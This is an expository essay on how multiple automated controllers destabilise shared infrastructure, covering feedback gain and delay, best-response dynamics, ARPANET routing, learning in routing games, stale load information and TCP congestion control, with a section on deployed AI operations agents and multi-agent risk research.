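# Instability when many autonomous agents manage the same infrastructure

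## How several controllers can destabilise a system they share

Computer networks, data centres and mobile phone systems depend on programs that monitor the equipment and adjust it without a person approving each step. One program moves traffic from a crowded link to an empty one, another adds servers when demand rises, and another turns radio transmitters down at night to save power. Often several such programs, from different companies or teams, act on the same equipment. Even when each program works as its designers intended, the equipment may swing between extremes, stop, or fail piece by piece. Engineers have dealt with this problem since the early internet. The older failures involved programs with short, fixed rules, and engineers now have to ask whether programs whose behaviour comes from training can cause the same kinds of failure.

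### The vocabulary of shared control

An *agent* is a program that observes a system and changes it without approval of each step. Some agents follow fixed rules. Others, called *learned agents*, get their behaviour from training. Examples include a language model that controls a server and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually chooses those that earn a higher score more often.

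Agents affect one another through *shared state*, the settings or load that several of them observe and change, such as a routing table or the queue of data waiting at a link. *Loop delay* is the time from an agent's action until the agents can observe its effect. *Gain* is how strongly the agents together react to a given deviation. A person in a shower with a long pipe has a loop delay of some seconds. If that person also turns the tap a long way whenever the water feels slightly cold, the gain is high, and the water alternates between too hot and too cold. Because gain is the combined reaction of all the agents, adding another agent raises it even if the existing ones do not change.

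In game theory, an agent's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given what the others are doing now. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. *Convergence* means that the system reaches an equilibrium and stays there. Much of the trouble with shared infrastructure arises because a system can have an equilibrium but never reach it.

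These systems tend to fail in one of three ways. In *oscillation*, the shared state keeps changing back and forth though nothing outside the system requires it to. For example, two people meet in a corridor, both step to the same side, then both step back, and neither gets past. In *deadlock*, each agent waits for something another holds, so none can proceed, like two cars that meet in the middle of a one-lane bridge with traffic queuing behind each. In a *cascade*, a failure spreads because the reaction to one fault overloads or disables the next component. For example, a city closes one bridge, drivers switch to the next until it jams, and then they turn to a third.

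### Reacting too strongly or too late

A small calculation shows how gain and delay produce oscillation among agents that have no quarrel with one another. Two servers share a stream of requests. Let x be the imbalance, the number of requests by which the first server's load exceeds an even split. N agents watch the servers, and all of them want x to be zero. In every round each agent shifts a fraction c of the imbalance it observes away from the busier server, but the load figures are d rounds old. One agent therefore moves c · x(t−d) requests, N agents move N times as many, and the imbalance in the next round is

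x(t+1) = x(t) − Nc · x(t−d).

Here Nc is the gain and d the loop delay. The imbalance dies away from every starting point if and only if Nc is greater than zero and less than 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). In *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, Matsunaga (1999) credits this result to Levin and May, who published it in a journal of population biology in 1976, and to Kuruklis. The upper limit is 2 when the agents have current figures, 1 when the figures are one round old, and about 0.62 when they are two rounds old. For long delays the limit is close to π/(2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves it.

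With c = 0.3 and d = 1, three agents give a gain of 0.9, which is below the limit of 1, and four give 1.2, which is above it. In the table, both systems start with an imbalance of 100 that has already lasted one round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 100 | 10 | −80 | −89 | −17 | 63 | 78 | 22 | −49 | −68 | −24 | 37 | 59 |
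| Four agents | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 | 129 | −101 | −255 | −134 | 172 | 333 | 127 |

In the first round the three agents observe an imbalance of 100 and shift 30 requests each, which leaves an imbalance of only 10. Their next reading is still the old 100, so they shift another 90 requests and overload the other side. The swings then shrink from 100 to 89, 78, 68 and 59. With four agents the combined shift is slightly larger, and the swings grow from 100 to 140, 191, 255 and 333. With a delay of one round and these gains, the size of the swing changes each round by a factor of √(Nc), where N is the number of agents and c is the fraction of the observed imbalance that each one shifts. The swings therefore shrink by about 5 per cent a round with three agents and grow by about 10 per cent with four. On real servers the growth would stop once the whole load was passing back and forth.

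Nothing in this system is defective. The fourth agent is identical to the other three, and an engineer who tested it alone would find that it removes an imbalance quickly. Its safety depends on how many other agents are running and how old their readings are. With c still at 0.3, the system stays stable with up to six agents if the readings are current, three if they are one round old, two if they are two rounds old, and one if they are three or four rounds old. If the readings are five rounds old, even one agent makes the system unstable.

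A designer could prevent the instability by having each agent divide its correction by N, the number of agents. Every agent would then need to know N, which is easy to arrange when one team builds them all and much harder when several companies do. The model is also easier to stabilise than most real systems, because its agents are identical, its delay is constant and its response is linear.

### Taking turns

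Agents often choose between options instead of making a correction of adjustable size, and the outcome then depends on which agents move and when. Suppose two roads connect two towns, and four cars travel between them, each with its own navigation agent. The travel time on each road, in minutes, equals the number of cars on it. All four cars start on road A, so each journey takes four minutes.

If the agents revise their choices one at a time, the system reaches an equilibrium in two moves. The first agent finds that its car would take one minute on road B and switches. The next compares three minutes on A with two on B and also switches. Each road now carries two cars, and any car that moved would take three minutes instead of two.

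This was bound to happen, and the proof uses a *potential function*, a single quantity that falls whenever any one agent improves its own position. For the roads, it is the sum of the travel times the cars would face on joining if they joined each road one at a time. Four cars on A give 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. After one car leaves for B, the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 on A plus 1 on B, or 7, so the potential falls by 3, exactly the time the moving car saves. These always match because a departing car removes the last number from the old road's sum (its old travel time) and adds a new last number to the other road's sum (its new one). Every selfish improvement therefore lowers the same total. There are only finitely many ways to place the cars, so the improvements must end, and they end only when no car has a better option.

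The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that the argument covers every *congestion game*, a situation in which agents choose among resources and the cost of each resource depends on how many use it. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) states that, in road traffic, agents that switch one at a time to their best responses therefore always end at an equilibrium. They may take a long time to reach it. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) notes that finding such an equilibrium belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method.

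When all four agents revise their choices at the same moment, each compares four minutes on A with one minute on an empty B, and all four cars move to B. In the next round they all move back. Each agent's calculation would be correct if the other cars stayed where they were, but they move every time. The potential stays at 10 after every round, although six equilibria exist, one for each way to put two cars on each road. As in the server example, the group over-reacts, because all four cars move when moving two would have removed the difference.

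Simultaneous moves do not always end like this. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) gives a counterexample in which they fail to converge although one-at-a-time moves succeed, but a single counterexample does not show how common the failure is. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) studied that question in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* by drawing games with a potential function at random. They proved that when two players have many actions each, simultaneous best responses almost always fall into a cycle of two states. With enough actions, this happens within about 16 rounds with 99 per cent probability. As in the corridor, two equilibria are within reach, but the players keep choosing actions that belong to different ones, so their actions never match.

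With three or more players, their simulations gave the opposite result, and the chance of reaching an equilibrium approached one as the number of actions grew. This offers little reassurance about infrastructure, because a random game has no particular symmetry, whereas four identical agents facing two identical servers have the same reasons to jump to the same one. Adding more such agents makes the jump larger.

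### Aims that leave no resting point

In the examples so far, the agents had compatible goals, and smaller adjustments, more recent measurements or taking turns would have stabilised the system. Other systems oscillate because no state would satisfy every agent. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of automation in telecommunications, describes one controller that uses more resources to raise throughput and another that removes resources to save energy. Each decision is reasonable locally, but together they can degrade the network.

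The thresholds at which two agents act determine whether the capacity they share can settle. Suppose the throughput agent adds capacity whenever the equipment is more than 50 per cent busy, and the energy agent switches capacity off whenever it is less than 60 per cent busy. At least one of them acts at every level of use, so the capacity never settles. If the two thresholds are swapped, neither agent acts between 50 and 60 per cent, so any level in that range is an equilibrium.

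With the original thresholds, no potential function can exist. The throughput agent benefits from raising capacity a step, and the energy agent benefits from lowering it again. A potential function would have to fall with both moves, yet return to its original value when the system returns to its original state. For the same reason, making the agents take turns does not stop the cycle, and slowing them down only lengthens it. Stopping it requires changing the agents' objectives or deciding which agent takes priority. Internet routing policies can also conflict in this way, leaving no stable set of routes for all the networks even though each network's policy is sensible on its own.

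Oscillations caused by over-reaction and by incompatible aims may look the same on a graph of the load. One test is to let the agents move one at a time, with fresh readings, and see whether the oscillation dies out. If it does, the aims were compatible. If it does not, the agents may still have an equilibrium, because some games have one but no potential function, and in those games the order of moves affects whether the agents reach it. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) contains a three-player example in which a random order must eventually lead to the equilibrium but a fixed rota need not. Across all games, the share in which a fixed rota leads to an equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the number of players or actions grows.

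### Why the question now concerns AI agents

Operators have begun to put learned agents to work on live systems. Deutsche Telekom has run an agent built on Google's Gemini models in its German mobile network since November 2025, and reports that in its first month the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets on its own. Microsoft reports that it has over 1,300 operations agents across its own cloud services and that they have mitigated 35,000 incidents. These agents have varying degrees of freedom. Microsoft lets customers choose how much an agent does, from recommending actions for a person to review to responding fully automatically. The agent that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released in 2026 works across Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and customers' own machines, though most of the successes AWS describes are investigations. In telecoms generally, as Pearce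 wrote in *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026), agents analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, while execution without human intervention remains a longer-term ambition.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. They argue that studying equilibria alone will miss these dynamics. They instead treat the agents and their environment as one dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time, as in the server example. These quantities are the agents' actions and the state of the environment, and also the agents' strategies if they keep learning. In the server example, c would then no longer be a constant that an engineer can check against a limit, because each agent would adjust it in response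 to the others.

The most familiar kind of instability is the feedback loop, which Hammond and colleagues illustrate with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The crash is a precedent from financial automation and provides little direct evidence about language models. Q-learning is an example closer to learned agents. It is a basic reinforcement-learning method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it will arrive at the best policy, but several agents with partly conflicting aims can cycle forever. Hammond and colleagues also describe abrupt changes of behaviour after a small change in conditions, of which the step from three agents to four is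 a small example. They also describe chaos, in which behaviour is so sensitive to its starting point that nobody can predict it far ahead. Researchers have found chaos even in simple routing games.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on these dynamics used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms, and that they knew of no case of chaos in the leading AI systems of early 2025. They base their concern on theory, experiments with simpler learners and precedents from older automation. One reason to expect AI agents to be more exposed to instability than a random collection of programs is that a vast number of seemingly different products may run on the same handful of models. Agents that share a model and receive the same signal are liable to do the same thing at the same moment, as the four cars did.

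The remedies they suggest for safety-critical systems act on quantities from the small examples. They suggest capping N, the number of interacting agents, limiting the size of learning updates so that no agent's reaction changes abruptly, and staggering updates so that the agents don't all change at once. They also propose enforced pauses when a system leaves set bounds, as when exchanges briefly halted trading during the flash crash. All of these measures require someone with authority over every agent on the system, and separately owned agents may have no such overseer.

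Hammond and colleagues observe that developers also build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use. According to a 2025 essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a practical reason is that testing interactions requires bringing together agents from different laboratories, and no framework required or even enabled the laboratories to do this.

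## Routing by measured delay, from the ARPANET to learning in routing games

The kind of over-reaction described in the two-server example happened in practice on the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. Its routers were agents with fixed rules. They all ran the same program, and each chose for itself which line to forward a packet of data on.

The 1969 program chose routes using the length of each line's queue at a single instant. Queue lengths fluctuate quickly at any level of traffic, so the routes were unstable and packets could travel in loops. A new program replaced it in May 1979. Each router now kept a map of the whole network that included the average delay packets had met on each line over ten seconds. When a line's average changed enough, the router at the end of that line sent the new figure to all the others, which then recalculated their paths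 to minimize total delay. McQuillan, Richer and Rosen, who designed the new program, wrote in *The New Routing Algorithm for the ARPANET* (1980) that it "does not suffer from long-term loops or oscillations".

That proved true only while traffic was light or moderate. In *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, Khanna and Zinky (1989), who worked at BBN, the company that had built the routers, describe what happened under heavy load. Packets hardly queue on a quiet line, so the measured delay is still accurate after the routers have acted on it. But most of the delay on a busy line is queueing, which depends on where the routers send their traffic next.

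Suppose two identical lines, A and B, connect two regions, and most of the traffic is on A. The router at A reports a long delay. The other routers then calculate that B is faster and send nearly all the traffic there. At the next measurement, the delay is long on B and short on A, so the traffic moves back. It keeps switching between the lines until the total traffic falls. At any moment, about half of the capacity between the regions is unused, although the traffic needs both lines.

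Three features of the design made the reaction so strong. A heavily loaded line could appear 20 times as costly as an idle one of the same speed, and a loaded slow line 127 times as costly as an idle fast one, so a path of 127 steps could look better than a direct connection. Nothing limited how much a line's cost could change between reports. All the routers responded at once, because they handled routing reports before other work. In the terms used for the two servers, the gain was high, and the loop delay was at least the ten seconds of a measurement period, while a packet usually crossed the network in less than one second.

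An equilibrium still existed. Khanna and Zinky modelled an average line, using the network's layout and peak-hour traffic from July 1987, and assumed that the traffic offered to the line would just fill it. The system converged if the reported cost started near the equilibrium, but if it started further away, the line swung between overload and idleness. A small disturbance could therefore push a settled network into an oscillation that did not die out.

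### The revised metric of 1987

BBN's remedy changed the cost that routers reported and kept the path calculation the same. Khanna and Zinky expressed costs in hops, where one hop is the cost of crossing an idle line, because a line loses traffic when its cost is high relative to the alternatives. In their model, an average line that reported a cost of four hops lost over 90 per cent of its traffic. The old metric assigned that cost to a line that was only 75 per cent full.

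Under the new scheme, a router first converted the measured delay into an estimate of how busy the line was. It averaged this estimate with the previous average, giving each equal weight, and converted the result into a routing metric that stayed flat until the line was about half full and then rose linearly. The router limited the change from the last reported value to little more than half a hop. It also kept the metric within fixed bounds, which for a standard line were 30 and 90 units, or one hop and three hops. A full line was therefore never counted as more than two hops longer than an idle one.

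The cap and the gentler slope lowered the gain. Under the new metric, the line that was 75 per cent full counted as two hops instead of four, and it lost less than 30 per cent of its traffic instead of over 90. The limit on movement also bounded how much traffic could leave in one round. Traffic with an almost equally good alternative route left first, and the routers could measure the result before any more followed.

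Averaging halved the weight of the newest reading, which weakened the immediate reaction, but it also kept old readings in the figure, which works like a longer loop delay. Khanna and Zinky say that averaging slowed the oscillation and so reduced the number of routing reports, and that the limit on movement kept the swings small.

An ARPANET packet carried only its destination, and each router along the way chose the next step. If some routers had used new costs while others still used old ones, packets could have gone round in loops. The routers therefore still changed routes together instead of taking turns, but they moved less traffic at a time.

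Two smaller changes dealt with sudden shifts in traffic. A line that came back into service started at its highest cost, so traffic returned to it gradually. The limit on cost increases was also one unit larger than the limit on decreases, so the cost of an oscillating line crept up by one unit with every cycle. Lines with the same load therefore drifted to slightly different costs, which left fewer exact ties between paths and reduced the amount of traffic that a tiny change in one cost could move.

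BBN installed the new metric in July 1987 and compared peak hours before and after.

| Peak-hour measurement | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between routers (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Time between a router's reports (seconds) | 22 | 26 |
| Path length as a multiple of the shortest possible | 1.24 | 1.14 |

Delay fell by almost half although traffic rose by 13 per cent, and the number of packets lost to congestion dropped sharply. This was a before-and-after comparison on a live network, and other things had changed too. The shortest possible paths for the August traffic were 18 per cent shorter than those for the May traffic. Khanna and Zinky accept that this explains part of the improvement but attribute most of it to steadier routes and better sharing of the load.

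The new metric no longer gave every packet the fastest path. Under heavy load, it sent some traffic on slightly longer routes so that the rest could move. It worked best when traffic consisted of many small flows, because a router sent everything for one destination down a single line and could not split a large flow. It succeeded largely because one company wrote the program for every router and could lower the gain of all of them together.

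### Learners on two links

The ARPANET's routers could not learn from their mistakes, and one might hope that agents which learn would settle down by themselves. Game theorists have studied this with a congestion game on two links. A total amount of traffic N has to cross from one side to the other. It consists of a very large number of agents, each too small to matter alone. If a share x of the traffic takes the first link, the links cost

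c₁ = αNx and c₂ = βN(1 − x),

where α and β are positive constants. At equilibrium both links cost the same, which happens when x = β/(α+β). Call this share b. For two equal links, b is one half.

The agents learn by *multiplicative weights update*, a standard method in machine learning and game theory. Each agent keeps a probability for each link. After every round it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that link's cost, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Expensive links thus become less likely. The number ε, between 0 and 1, is the *step size*, which sets how far an agent moves in response to one round's costs. If all the agents start with the same probabilities and α + β is scaled to 1, the share on the first link follows

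x(t+1) = x(t) / [x(t) + (1 − x(t)) · exp(a(x(t) − b))], with a = N · ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The outcome depends on b and on a, which combines total demand with the step size. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved in *The route to chaos in routing games* that the equilibrium repels the system whenever a is greater than 2/(b(1 − b)). For equal links, this limit is 8. Up to that value, every starting point with some traffic on both links leads to the even split, and above it almost all lead to endless alternation between two states.

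This is the same limit that applies to the two servers when their readings are up to date. Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the deviation shrinks only if the gain, ab(1 − b), stays below 2. The limit still applies to agents that learn, because they also have to decide how strongly to react.

The table tracks the traffic on two equal links, below and above the stability limit, starting with 60 per cent on the first link. With a step size of 0.01, a = 6 corresponds to a demand of about 600 units and a = 10 to about 1,000. The system becomes unstable at about 800 units.

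| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on first link, a = 6 (%) | 60 | 45 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share on first link, a = 10 (%) | 60 | 36 | 70 | 24 | 81 | 16 | 85 | 15 | 85 |

At the lower demand, each swing is about half as large as the one before. At the higher demand, the swings grow until the share alternates between about 14.5 and 85.5 per cent, even though the agents, learning rule and step size are the same. Chotibut and colleagues call the demand at which the behaviour changes the network's carrying capacity. This threshold is easy to miss in testing, because a system that passes every test at today's traffic may be only slightly below it.

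Averages can also hide this instability. Chotibut and colleagues proved that each link's long-run average share of traffic always equals its equilibrium share, even when the system never comes near equilibrium. Daily averages from the second run would show two evenly used links, but the average delay per unit of traffic would be about 50 per cent higher than with a steady even split. As demand rises further, nearly all the traffic jumps from one link to the other in each round, and the average delay approaches double the optimum, the worst possible result.

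When the links are unequal, the alternation between two states can give way to longer cycles as demand grows, and to chaos at high enough demand. With b = 0.75 and a = 24, for which the limit is about 10.7, two runs that start with 50 and 51 per cent of the traffic on the first link have 75 and 14 per cent there after six rounds. An operator could not measure the starting state precisely enough to forecast such a system for long.

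### What keeps the learners stable

The same two maps, with a = 10 and a = 24, appeared earlier in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017). That paper studies two agents instead of a large population, and its cycles and chaos arise when both agents start with identical probabilities. Its main result, however, is a proof that a second version of the learning rule converges. This linear version multiplies a link's probability by 1 − ε · cost instead of (1 − ε) to the power of the cost, and textbooks treat the two versions as almost interchangeable. The linear version converges in every congestion game, with any number of agents, even if their step sizes differ. The proof shows that the expected value of the game's potential function falls in every round, even though all the agents move at once.

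The two versions behave differently in their example of two equal links, which uses an extremely large step size of 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.99995. If both agents choose the first link with probability 60 per cent, the power version changes that probability to 36 per cent, as in the second row of the table, and the agents end up in the cycle. The linear version changes it to 50 per cent in a single round. When the costs of both links are close to the equilibrium value, the linear version reacts to a difference in cost only about two-fifths as strongly as the power version.

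The guarantee holds as long as 1 − ε · cost stays positive for the largest cost an agent could meet. In a network where costs rise with traffic, that largest cost rises with the number of agents. Each agent therefore has to know how bad congestion could become if everyone chose the same link, and reduce its step size accordingly, much as in the server example.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, make the same criticism of convergence guarantees for large populations generally. The proofs scale the step size down by the worst possible congestion, so the agents barely respond to the delays they actually meet. With step sizes suited to those delays, several other standard learning methods, including a form of gradient descent, also produce cycles or chaos. The damage grows quickly when delay rises more than in proportion to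 traffic. If the delay on a link grows with the cube of its traffic, moving everyone back and forth between two equal links causes eight times as much delay as splitting them evenly.

A common alternative is to start with large steps and shrink them over time. The usual guarantee then concerns *regret*, the difference between the delay an agent experienced and the delay it would have experienced by always using the best single link. Average regret tends to zero, but the standard bound is proportional to the largest possible delay and falls only with the square root of the number of rounds. Ten times the demand therefore requires about a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Chotibut and colleagues also show that if demand keeps growing in proportion to the square root of time, the growth cancels out the usual shrinking of the steps, and the system can stay chaotic forever.

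In simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan, 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant that learns only from the option it tried both failed to settle, and both did worse than having devices choose whichever network looked best. The main cause was slow learning. A designer therefore has to choose learning steps small enough for stability but large enough to be useful within a realistic time.

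Identical agents are the simplest case to analyse, but real populations are more varied, and variety does not reliably prevent chaos. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved that chaos can arise in a large, diverse population whose agents remember how well past actions served them. Forgetting may help more, since discounting old experience kept some systems out of chaos in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (2023), a study of two-link games. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) similarly summarises the research as showing that complex behaviour persists when learning rates differ or adapt, while memory loss can prevent chaos under certain conditions.

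The exact form of the learning rule also matters. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three rules that become identical when the steps are infinitely small. With steps of ordinary size, they can behave very differently, even in simple symmetric games with two choices. A proof about the continuous-time version of a learning method therefore does not guarantee that a program acting once a minute will behave the same way.

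All these results concern short mathematical rules. They show that learning alone is not enough to make shared systems stable, but they can't be used to work out the gain of a neural network or a language model. No formula gives that gain, so researchers would have to measure it in experiments.

### Acting on old information

The proofs for two links assume that after each round every agent learns the cost of both links, including the one it did not use, and can act on this information in the next round. Real agents often have older figures. If the costs were one more round out of date, the limit on the gain would fall from 2 to 1, and the limit on a for equal links would fall from 8 to 4. The calm run in the table, with a = 6, would then be unstable.

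Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* studies agents that see outdated queue lengths and cannot learn. Jobs arrive at random at a group of servers, and each job chooses one. A notice board shows the length of every queue, but the servers update it only every T units of time, where one unit is the average time a server needs for a job. The paper compares three ways of choosing: pick a server at random, pick two at random and take the one with the shorter posted queue, or take the server with the shortest posted queue.

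Joining the shortest queue is the best choice when the board is up to date. In simulations with 100 servers that were busy 90 per cent of the time, it became worse than choosing a server at random once the board was slightly old. Choosing the shorter queue of two random servers beat both strategies over a wide range of update intervals, and it beat comparing three servers over much of that range. A random choice was best only when the board was very old. The pattern was similar with eight servers.

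An example with 100 servers shows why. At this load, about ten servers are idle at a typical moment, and about 90 jobs arrive in one unit of time. If the board is one unit old and every job goes to a server the board lists as idle, each of those ten receives about nine jobs but can finish only about one in that time. If each job instead compares two random servers, it has about a 19 per cent chance of finding one of the ten, so they receive about 17 jobs in total, fewer than two each. The jobs still favour short queues, but much less strongly, so the gain is lower.

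Mitzenmacher calls the rush to the same few servers herd behaviour and recommends randomness for *symmetry breaking*, which means making identical agents act differently. Randomness helps only if it also weakens the group's reaction. The learners on two links also choose at random, but they all shift their probabilities in the same direction at the same time, and in a large population the individual differences average out.

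He also found that jobs herd less when the ages of their queue information differ. When every job used queue lengths from exactly T units earlier, choosing the shortest queue did as badly as with the periodic board. When the age varied randomly from job to job around the same average, all the strategies that used the board did far better, because jobs that arrived together had different information and a few had almost current figures. An operator could apply this to automated agents by sending them measurements at scattered times instead of broadcasting to all of them at once.

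Another remedy came from TranSend, a working system whose builders had seen "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" because it refreshed its load figures periodically. They let each new job immediately add itself to the posted length of the queue it chose, so that later choices took into account jobs the servers had not yet reported. In Mitzenmacher's simulations with 100 servers and long update intervals, this did better than comparing two random servers. However, it requires a central record that every agent updates honestly, whereas an agent can compare two random servers without the others' cooperation.

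## The 1986 congestion collapse and the rule that ended it

Routers can move traffic from one line to another, but they cannot reduce it. When every path is full, the computers sending data have to slow down. In October 1986, they made the congestion worse instead. Throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first of a series of congestion collapses on the internet. In a *congestion collapse*, a system is fully busy but completes almost no useful work, usually because of retries.

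The agents in this case were copies of TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, which runs on the computers at both ends of a connection. The sender divides data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. The sender's *window* is the maximum number of unacknowledged packets it may have in transit at once. If an acknowledgement does not arrive before a timer runs out, the sender assumes the network lost the packet and resends it. The shared state is the queue at the busiest router on the path, and the loop delay is the round-trip time, from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement.

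### Resending that caused more delay

A sender cannot observe the queues inside the network, so it has to guess how long to wait before resending a packet. The TCP specification suggested keeping a running average of the round-trip time and waiting twice that long. Jacobson calculated that this was enough only at loads up to 30 per cent. As load rises, queueing delays become longer and more variable. At 75 per cent load, round-trip times can vary by a factor of 16.

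Suppose the average round trip is one second, so senders set their timers to two, and a busy router then pushes the round trip up to three. After two seconds, the senders resend packets that are still on their way, which Jacobson compares to "pouring gasoline on a fire". The duplicates lengthen the queue at the router, so more timers run out and the senders produce more duplicates.

The ARPANET's routers had reacted too strongly to congestion, but they did at least move traffic away from the busy line. The TCP senders responded to an overload by adding to it. Jacobson models the effect with the equation

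L(i) = A + γ · L(i−1),

where L(i) is the average queue in time interval i, A is the contribution of new traffic, and γ is the fraction of the previous interval's load that carries over, including the resending it provokes. With A = 10, the queue settles at 20 if γ is 0.5 and at 100 if γ is 0.9. If γ reaches 1, the queue never settles, and above 1 it grows exponentially. The software that manages Amazon's cloud suffered a collapse of the same general kind in October 2025.

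In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) blamed much of the trouble on how programmers had implemented the protocols rather than on the protocols themselves. The "obvious" implementations could respond to congestion in exactly the wrong way.

### Jacobson's remedies

Jacobson started from a principle he called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, its sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Acknowledgements make this easy, because each one confirms that a packet has arrived. They also come back no faster than the slowest link can deliver packets, so a sender that waits for them automatically matches the speed of that link. Jacobson looked for the places where TCP broke the principle and fixed each one.

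One of the changes was to the timer, which now tracks how much the round-trip time usually deviates from its average. The sender waits for the average plus twice that deviation before treating a packet as lost. If the average is one second, it waits 1.2 seconds when the typical deviation is 0.1 seconds and 2.6 seconds when it is 0.8. The sender therefore detects losses sooner on a quiet network and waits longer on a busy one.

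When a sender has to resend the same packet repeatedly, it now waits longer each time, usually twice as long. This is called *exponential backoff*. With a fixed timer of one second, a sender that gets no answer resends about 60 times in a minute. With doubling, it resends five times, after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. Jacobson argued that only exponential backoff would work, although he noted that in theory even this cannot guarantee stability with an unlimited number of users.

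New connections also caused trouble, because they had no acknowledgements to pace them. A computer on a fast local network could send eight packets in a row at 200 times the speed of the long-distance line. Under *slow start*, a sender begins with a window of one packet and enlarges it by one for every acknowledgement. The window doubles with each round trip, so it reaches 32 packets after five. On one test connection without slow start, the sender used only 35 per cent of the available capacity for new data and sent some data five times. With slow start, it took about two seconds to reach full speed and then used the full capacity without resending anything.

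These changes stop a sender from resending needlessly, but its window may still be too large for the path. Jacobson reasoned that on most paths fewer than 1 per cent of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a lost packet almost always meant a full queue. Every network already supplied this signal, so the routers needed no modification. When a timer runs out, the sender records half its current window as a threshold and goes back to slow start. Once the window reaches the threshold, it grows by only about one packet per round trip. If a sender loses a packet with a window of 16, its window grows from 1 packet to 2, 4 and 8, then to 9, 10 and 11.

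In the equation for the queue, congestion causes exponential growth, so senders have to cut back at least as fast. Subtracting a fixed amount would be too slow, so they reduce their sending by a constant factor. Jacobson justified the choice of one half more loosely. If a steady connection suddenly loses a packet, another connection has probably just started sharing its path, and each should then get half the capacity.

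To test the changes, Jacobson ran four simultaneous one-megabyte transfers over a single slow link, with windows large enough to overflow its queue. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats. The link was overloaded, yet only 75 per cent of its capacity carried new data, and one of the four connections got less than a tenth of its fair share. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and after about 20 seconds of shrinking oscillations the senders ran at the full speed of the link. Jacobson chose these conditions to provoke congestion, but they were close to everyday use, since two simultaneous connections between Berkeley and MIT were enough to overflow the path between them.

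A test with four connections is weak evidence of how the method would work with millions. Stronger evidence came later, as the internet grew to tens of millions of computers and links using the same basic method, with no sender having a count of the others on its path. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, calls this record "outstandingly successful".

### Why the shares become equal

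Jacobson took the combination of steady growth and proportional cuts from Jain, who worked at Digital Equipment Corporation. This combination is called additive increase with multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explains why AIMD gives competing senders equal shares even though none of them knows what the others are doing.

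In their model, several senders share one link. In every round, the network sends them all the same signal, which indicates only whether the link is overloaded. Suppose the link can carry 100 units and two senders start at 80 and 10. While there is room, each adds one unit per round. When their total exceeds 100, both halve their rates. The table gives the rates just before each cut.

| Cut | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
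|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sender | 86 | 68 | 59 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 51.1 |
| Second sender | 16 | 33 | 41.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| Difference | 70 | 35 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Adding the same amount to both rates doesn't change the difference between them, and halving both rates halves it, so the rates get closer with every cut.

Other combinations do not have this effect. If the senders add and subtract fixed amounts, the difference stays at 70, and they end up near 85 and 15. If they raise and lower their rates by percentages, the ratio stays at eight to one, and they end up near 89 and 11. Multiplicative increase with additive decrease is worse. If both senders grow by 10 per cent a round and subtract 10 units on overload, their rates after the first cut are 86.8 and 2.1. The second cut reduces the smaller sender to zero, where it stays because percentage increases cannot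 raise a rate of zero.

Chiu and Jain proved that any linear rule using only a sender's own rate and the one-bit signal reaches full use of the link and equal shares from any starting point only if the decrease is purely multiplicative and the increase includes a fixed amount. A purely additive increase equalises the shares fastest.

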